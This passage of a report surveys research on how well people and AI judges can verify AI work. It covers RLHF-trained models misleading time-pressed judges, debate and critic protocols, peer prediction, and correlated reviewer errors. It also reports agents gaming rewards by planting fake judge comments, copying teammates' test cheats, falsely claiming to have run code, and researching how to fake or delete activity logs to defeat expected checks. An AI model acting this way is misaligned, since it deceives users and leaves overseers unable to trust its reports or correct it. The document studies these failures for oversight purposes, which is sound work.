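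In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, as buyers of used cars. One fraudster controlled some of the 12 sellers and replaced any identity whose ratings fell too low. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and fraudulent ones much lower ratings, but buyers didn't use the difference systematically. Still, fraudulent sellers earned only 10% to 17% of revenue even when they made up nine of the 12. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer and six fraudulent sellers, telling the buyer to examine listings skeptically cut the fraudulent share by about 30%.

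### What the games reveal about AI oversight

A model that cheats after being told "Your only objective is to maximize your own payoff" is following its instructions. Its cheating shows that it can find a profitable fraud and will commit it in a game, but doesn't show that training has given it a desire for profit.

The sellers with no stated goal are more informative, because they also cheated. But they were still instructed to find a strategy for the game, and in markets without liability they were told that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and did not mention patients or car owners. A model might reasonably have inferred that it should try to win. The same model could behave differently when a user asks for help with a real medical bill.

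Running many simulations doesn't remove this doubt, because 50 runs with one model and one prompt are more like asking one person the same question 50 times than asking 50 people. The runs show how consistent the answer is, but not whether another model or a differently worded prompt would give the same one.

The results are more directly relevant to companies that write instructions for AI systems. A company that tells its AI sales assistant to maximize revenue has given it much the same goal as Erlei's selfish sellers. An auditor could read those instructions and confirm that the company uses them. This would make a disclosed goal more credible than a promise from a human seller, such as a mechanic, whose motives nobody can inspect.

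Disclosing a model's instructions shows buyers only what the company asked the model to do. Disclosure worked in Erlei's market because the model largely did what its instructions implied. If training had given a model a different aim, a buyer who read its instructions would be misled. An auditor would also need to test the model's behavior, but a model with a different aim could still pass if it recognized the tests.

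## Experiments on how well people judge AI work

In the simulated markets, GPT-5.1 kept buying from sellers who had cheated it as long as their prices were low. People may be better judges. In some experiments, researchers ask people to judge an AI system's work before they rely on it. In others, they ask people who have already used a system how much it helped.

### Advice about dots too numerous to count

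*Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether people can tell how good an algorithm's advice is. Its 1,263 American participants saw 16 pictures, each with between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. For each picture, they guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. Closer guesses earned more money.

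The algorithm's estimates were much too low because it counted the dots in three small areas, all at the edges of the picture where there were fewer dots, and scaled up the average.

One group saw only the algorithm's estimates. A second group also got an explanation, which showed the three areas and described the method. A third group learned the correct number after each round, and a fourth got both the explanation and the correct number. The table shows the average factor by which second guesses differed from the algorithm's estimate and from the correct number. For example, a guess of 1,000 is off by a factor of 2 if the picture has 2,000 dots.

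| Help | Difference from the estimate | Difference from the correct number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

On average, participants without help moved toward the algorithm's estimate in every round. Some noticed that its estimates were repeatedly too low, but one participant thought they were too high. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people treat such advice as a credence good, like organic food.

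Participants were not necessarily wrong to listen to the algorithm. In 14 of the 16 rounds, it was closer to the truth than the unaided group's first guesses were on average. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), the revised version of the paper, moves the argument about credence goods to an appendix and warns that the result depends heavily on the task.

The explanation made people trust the algorithm less, but it didn't help them guess better. Apparently they realized that the estimate was unreliable but didn't know what number to use instead. The 2022 version concluded that the explanation made guesses worse. The 2025 version says only that it didn't improve them, because the harm was much smaller when the researchers excluded guesses below 100. Like verifiability in the market for repairs, the explanation let participants see what the algorithm had done but not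 how far off the result was.

Revealing the correct answer did improve people's guesses. It turned the accuracy of the advice from a credence attribute into an experience attribute, because participants learned how wrong each estimate was after using it. This requires someone to know the answer. The researchers knew it because they had made the pictures, but a company using AI advice on a one-time merger may never learn what the best decision would have been.

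Some of the improvement probably came from participants getting better at estimating dots themselves, rather than at judging the algorithm. A participant who had just learned that one picture held 2,000 dots could compare the next picture with it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the correct answers but got no advice.

The 2025 version adds 302 participants who received both kinds of help and saw a different mix of pictures. In every second round, the dots were spread evenly, so the algorithm's method worked well. They followed the advice more closely in those rounds. Earlier research found that people tend to abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. Biermann and colleagues suggest that their participants were more discerning because they could understand why the algorithm failed.

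### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The dot-counting algorithm was inaccurate, but nobody had trained it to win people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people with little time judge the output of models that were trained to win approval. They used two small language models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are best treated as historical results.

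In the reading task, the model picked one of two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had studied the passages without a time limit and written far more thorough tests for the programs.

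The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because in a pilot study the judges had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
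|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before training | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| Judgments that were wrong, after training | 59% | 48% | 46% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, before training | 41% | 47% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, after training | 65% | 70% | 48% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were barely more correct. With the specific reward, readers did worse than chance. In their theory, Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation.

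The judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. The trained reading model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently, while the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which was hard to check by reading. Its faulty programs often passed every test a judge wrote, while the earlier model's typically failed the first.

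With unlimited time, correctness would have been a search attribute in both tasks, because the judge had the whole passage or could keep testing the program. The time limit made correctness a credence attribute for many answers, because a proper check would have taken too long. People who rate answers for AI developers, or who ask a chatbot a quick question, often lack the time for a proper check too.

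When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled judges far less often. The problem was therefore what the reward measured rather than the training method. This supports the report's central claim more strongly than the fall in judges' accuracy does alone, because the hidden quality improved once the reward depended on it.

Researchers had previously detected faulty programs with almost perfect accuracy by examining the internal activity of a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did little better than chance on their model, whose misleading programs were an unintended result of training.

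The study has two main limits besides the age of its models. Judges rated the answers without using them, so the study doesn't show what they would have discovered later. The programming reward was deliberately based on a weak way of checking, although it matched the judges' ratings almost as well as the judges matched one another. OpenAI's 2025 word-count experiment produced a similar gap between apparent and real quality, but its judge was a weak language model, so it doesn't show how often newer models would fool people.

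### Paying too much for a forecast

Buyers also have to decide what AI advice is worth. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka looked at charts of unnamed stocks and forecast each price 30 days ahead. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, with one point deducted for each percentage point of error. The students then stated the most they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points, before forecasting the same stocks again.

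The computer drew a random price for each piece of advice, and students who had offered at least that much bought it at the drawn price, so they had no reason to understate what they would pay. Some students could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, others could buy the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, and others the average forecast of 233 other students.

| Source of the advice | Average offer | Highest offer that would have avoided an average loss |
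|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.0 | 0 |
| Professionals | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Students | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Students offered the most for the least accurate source. Those who bought the algorithm's advice improved their forecasts by 0.07 points on average, while students in the same group who didn't buy it improved by 0.5 points. The students knew nothing about any source's record when they made their offers, so they had to take accuracy on trust.

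Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment with 201 people and much better feedback. After each of 20 rounds, participants saw the actual price, the advice, their own forecasts, and how much they would have gained by relying on the advice, even if they hadn't bought it. This made accuracy an experience attribute and let participants compare the advice with their own forecasts.

Participants still overpaid for the algorithm's advice. Their offers fell somewhat over the 20 rounds, but the value of the advice fell too, because their own forecasts improved by about two points. In the second half, the algorithm no longer improved their forecasts by a statistically significant amount. Participants offered more after the algorithm had improved their forecasts, but didn't respond to whether the improvement had been worth the price.

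Seeing the correct answers therefore helped people more with dots than with stocks. One likely reason is that stock prices are noisy, so a bad forecaster often looks good for a round or two, whereas the dot-counting algorithm made the same kind of mistake every time. A person who asks an AI system a single medical or legal question has less to learn from than either group, because she sees at most one outcome and may not know what caused it.

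The experiment tested one forecasting algorithm, and its participants were mostly or entirely students. None of the advisers stood to gain from the sale. The experiment doesn't show what people would pay for advice from a language model, or how they would react to one that was trying to sell them something.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

The participants in these experiments judged work they hadn't asked for, on tasks they didn't know well. Experienced programmers who use AI in their own projects should be able to judge its work much better. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether these programmers could tell how much time AI saved them.

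The experiment involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied a time of 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting about 61 or 62 minutes.

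### Why using something may not reveal its value

The developers knew how long each task had taken, so time was an experience attribute. But the time AI saved was a credence attribute. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken her without it, so, like the driver with the new engine, she can't compare the two.

Each developer did only about eight tasks with AI and eight without, and some tasks are much harder than others, so a 19% slowdown would be hard to notice by comparing average times. If task times typically vary by 60% around their average, the difference between two averages of eight tasks has a standard error of about 30%. The researchers could detect the slowdown because they combined all the developers' tasks and adjusted for how difficult each one had seemed beforehand.

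Random assignment thus served as a test that revealed a quality ordinary use had hidden. However, the trial measured only the time saved. Other programmers reviewed most of the code, and the time spent on their corrections counted toward the total, so faster but visibly sloppy work wouldn't have looked like a gain. A flaw that the reviewers also missed would not have affected the result.

### Measuring the benefit again

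The slowdown may no longer hold. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving or a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

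Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. If she holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

Developers in the first trial were also selective about which tasks they submitted. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. As people come to depend on a tool, they become less willing to work without it, which makes it harder to measure how much the tool helps.

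Surveys avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI, but they rely on the same judgment that failed in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. AI made her ten times as fast at that task, but without it she might have skipped the chart and spent the hour on something more useful. Her estimate should therefore compare the chart with what she would otherwise have done, which is even harder to imagine than doing the same task by hand.

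METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. The researchers think this is probably because staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two of them had public work to inspect, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains.

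Counting output doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), on METR's website, calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer or worse code, the true gain is smaller, and you can't tell from the number of lines whether it does.

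A developer can also get more done while creating problems for her colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing their code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

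## Experiments with AI reviewers as a second opinion

If AI systems produce more work than people can check, other AI systems could help check it. How much they help may depend on whether the judge lacks information or skill. A judge who lacks information could find the right answer if somebody showed her the relevant passage, but one who lacks skill may be unable to use the evidence even when she has all of it.

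### Judges who hadn't read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied judges who lacked information. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a person or another model, chose between the answers without seeing the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were accurate. In another version, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

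| Help | Human judges correct | Model judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters led model judges to more accurate verdicts, while a more persuasive single adviser led them to less accurate ones. This supports the assumption that the truth is easier to defend when someone is arguing against it.

Debate helped less when judges lacked skill than when they lacked information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with models as judges. In three tasks, only the debaters could see an article that contained the answer. Debate helped all but the weakest judge on these tasks, though judges did better when they could read the article themselves. In the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters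 saw but was usually less capable. There, judges did only slightly better with debate than when answering alone, or no better.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and neither trained the debaters through repeated debates.

### A critic for code

OpenAI tested a simpler kind of second opinion on programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code, using programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. They could read and run the code, so skill and time were the main limits on their reviews.

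The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The contractors who compared the reviews had a description of the known bug. Their comparison therefore shows that the critic could find bugs, but not that someone without the description would have known which criticisms to believe.

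### Judges who have to check the critic

Later experiments suggest when criticism helps a judge who lacks skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weaker models a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. In one version, the stronger model also defended its answer. Another version also included a critic, which could agree or disagree.

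The critic made judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models. The gains were between 7 and 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. They came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the mistake.

In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges also did less checking of their own. One judge started summarizing the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and the share of its correct verdicts that included its own check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

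Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

A less adversarial format may suit very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones.

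People seem to gain from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. About half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges lacked knowledge of the topic, but the debaters had no hidden text to quote and relied on what they had learned in training.

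Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still not much better than tossing a coin. A single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

Results for model judges varied. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. None of the ways of combining several model judges significantly improved accuracy.

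### Training against a critic

A critic that helps with ordinary answers may fail once a model has learned what the judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested debate during training. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model that could solve about two-thirds of them itself judged the solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

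Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to add comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's answers didn't get worse after peaking.

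| What determined the reward | Highest share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The known right answers | 77.3% |

The absence of a later decline matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and might train a model well past that point.

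This experiment supports the claim that training on visible qualities doesn't protect hidden ones. It also shows that a second opinion can partly protect hidden qualities even when the judge lacks skill, at least for problems with definite answers.

The critic, however, had the same incentive as an inspector paid for each fault found. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing earned no reward. With an even weaker judge, it often made up quotations from the solution. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

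In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the answers improved, but the critic increasingly misled the judge. The benefit of debate training may therefore depend on details such as the word limit.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, so a reviewer from another company may miss the same errors as a developer's own model. The paper measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models that pick among them at random will agree a third of the time. Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same basic design, and also if both were more accurate.

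*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence. Both measures correct for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because they are both right.

Choosing AI reviewers is difficult for a developer because the most accurate ones are individually the most useful but also the most likely to miss the same errors.

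Several later studies estimated the size of this effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within panels of Qwen3 models had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test. If each reviewer missed 20% of flaws and their errors had a correlation of 0.95, two reviewers together would still miss 19.2%. Panels of MiniMax models had lower correlations, of about 0.7. Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

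In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model. When the models debated their verdicts, no group did better than its strongest member.

AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three unbiased forecasts with the same typical error reduces that error by about 32% if the correlation is 0.2, but by only about 8% if it is 0.77.

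An automated judge's confidence may be a poor guide to which of its errors a panel will catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge was confident but disagreed with the reference answer. A panel of three language models agreed with the judge in 82 of them. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the reference answers rather than errors shared by the judge and the panel, but a developer relying on the panel would have had no warning of either.

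These results are consistent with the successful experiments with critics, because finding a fault in an answer is a different task from producing one. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. Even a copy of the model that wrote an answer may therefore notice a mistake in it.

### Do models favor their own work?

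A reviewer could also be biased toward work that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports such a bias, and *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) notes that models better at recognizing their own work favored it more.

Later research suggests that models' bias toward their own answers is smaller than it seemed. A model that can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes wrongly choose its own, but it might make the same mistake if another model had written that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared the two situations and found that this uncertainty explained, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Once this was accounted for, half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

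*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the models shared a preference for model-written text in general, but it detected no preference for a model's own text over text by other models. Using a reviewer from another company would remove a bias toward the reviewer's own work, but not a preference that all the reviewers share.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reviewers and workers can also become less independent by seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents solved programming problems where one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it as faulty. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

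Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. The table combines results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
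| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission and learn from it how to pass the test. When a cheat is rejected, they no longer have that permission, but they can still learn the method. Removing rejected work from the record might therefore help, though he didn't test this.

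In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which led some agents to sacrifice hidden quality.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

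Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After one warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. A second opinion given after approval may therefore come too late to stop other agents from copying the cheat.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the large total reflects that model's behavior more than that of AI agents in general. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

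### Scoring experts against each other

All these reviewers have to judge whether an answer is good. Peer prediction, a method from economics, avoids this by scoring each expert's answer on how well it helps predict the other experts' answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models. Their slides explain the idea with a puzzle: how many full turns does a circle of radius 1 make as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the right answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. A person who can't solve the puzzle can therefore find out who knows more by comparing how well people predict each other's answers.

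In the version for language models, a separate and possibly much weaker model acts as the predictor. It estimates the probability *p* that one expert will give a particular answer, then reads a second expert's answer and revises its estimate to *q*. If the first expert does give that answer, the second expert's score is

log *q* − log *p*.

The predictor doesn't need to be told which answer is true. Suppose it starts at 20%. An informative answer that raises this to 60% earns log 3, or about 1.1 points, and a misleading one that lowers it to 5% loses about 1.4 points.

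If all the experts and the predictor start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect a higher score by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives an expert a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues proved that this remains approximately true when starting beliefs differ, provided there are enough experts and predictors and they are representative of the same population.

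The researchers tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions, using models from 2024 or earlier. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction worked on models more than 100 times the predictor's size.

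The method's success varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need to test the method on questions with known answers before using it on similar questions whose answers are unknown.

The method is also vulnerable to collusion, because the theorems consider only experts who lie on their own. In one test with four experts, the method penalized a lone deceiver but rewarded deception when two or more experts deceived. The method worked better against a deceptive majority when it used a much smaller predictor. Errors that models share without colluding could cause similar trouble, since one model's mistake would help predict another's.

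Peer prediction also gives an expert no reason to reveal information that it knows no other expert has, because this wouldn't help predict anyone else's answer. For example, an AI system that had hidden a flaw in a program, and knew that no other system could find it, would gain nothing by reporting it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no expert can be sure it is the only one with a piece of information, but they consider this a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

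## What is observed in AI services already in use

Researchers designed most of the markets and tests described so far, but evidence about AI services in ordinary use comes mainly from bills, complaints, court records and inspections, which are harder to interpret. A garage both does the work and charges for it, but in an AI service a company sets the prices and sends the bill, and a model does the work. The company's staff can intend to cheat a customer. It is less clear whether a model can, but training can reward it for cheating, and it can also make mistakes.

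### Bills for hidden reasoning

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company bills for those tokens too. But it often shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. A customer's bill might list 200 tokens for the answer and 6,000 for the reasoning. She can't tell whether the model wrote fewer tokens than she was billed for, which would be overcharging, or wrote more than the question needed, which would be overtreatment.

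Velasco and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the bill for the visible answer is also hard to check. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "butterfly" as two tokens, "butter" and "fly", but the company could bill for nine, one for each letter, and the customer would see the same word.

One possible safeguard is to make the company disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that an implausible division of the text into tokens would stand out. Velasco and colleagues proved that a dishonest company then can't expect to find the longest plausible division in a practical amount of time. But a simple algorithm still found plausible divisions long enough to bring in significant extra money in many cases.

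They also proved that a company has no reason to misreport tokens only if the price of a token depends on how many characters it contains. The simplest such scheme charges the same amount for every character. A company whose tokens average four characters could charge a quarter of its token price per character and earn about the same. The customer can check the charge for her answer by counting its characters, but she still couldn't check a charge for reasoning she never sees.

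This research establishes that companies have an incentive to overcharge, not that any company has done so.

A company could also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the output of the original models, and found detectable differences in 11. A company that knowingly sold a cheaper version as the original was overcharging. But the differences may also have come from software errors or undisclosed settings, and the test can't show which.

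The researchers could compare the services with the original models because Meta publishes them. Customers of a company that keeps its models private can't do this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a service's answers can also miss subtler substitutions, such as when the service sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

### Agents that report work they didn't do

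A model that claims to have done work it didn't do is doing something similar to overcharging. In 2025, the research organization Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model still often said it had run code, and once claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested several explanations that don't require intent. For example, the model couldn't see its reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so it may have had to guess when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

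A user can tell that a chatbot doesn't own a laptop, but when an agent that can run tests says that all the tests passed, she has no similar clue to whether that is true.

Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and was deceptive about it. Asking an agent what it did may not reveal the problem. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

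A log of the agent's actions would show whether it ran the tests, if the agent couldn't alter the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would check how they had found their answers, so they researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their work and developed working techniques for faking their use of tools. Preparing to defeat an expected check is strong evidence of intent, at least in the sense of acting toward a goal.

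### Invented court cases

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. This was undertreatment, since the lawyers needed legal research and got text that only looked like it. ChatGPT gained nothing by misleading them, so error is the most natural explanation. Tests that reward guessing over answering "I don't know" may have made such errors more likely.

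The lawyers could have looked up the cases before filing the brief, and the other side discovered the problem by trying to find them. Whether a case exists is therefore a search attribute for anyone with access to a legal database. But most clients can't tell whether the brief left out a better case, which makes that a credence attribute for them. Court records contain many more examples of nonexistent cases than of omitted ones, because it is much easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that a better one was missed.

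Even when a court finds a false citation, the cause may not be obvious. Legal Tech Monitor describes *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Foods*, a 2026 case in New Jersey in which a paralegal misunderstood an instruction to cite cases from the local federal circuit. She took real quotations from cases elsewhere and attributed them to local ones, and both the court and the opposing side suspected AI.

### How often agents cheat on tasks

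Complaints and court cases don't show how common a failure is, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. The security company Gray Swan therefore measures cheating on tasks it designed itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results below come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

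| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The models faced the same scenarios, so the gap must come largely from how their developers built and trained them.

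A user's chance of catching the agent depends on how it cheats. Faisal describes three kinds of cheating:

- **Tampering with the scoring.** A user who relies on the score sees a success. She could detect the cheating by testing the work herself, or might find out later when it fails.
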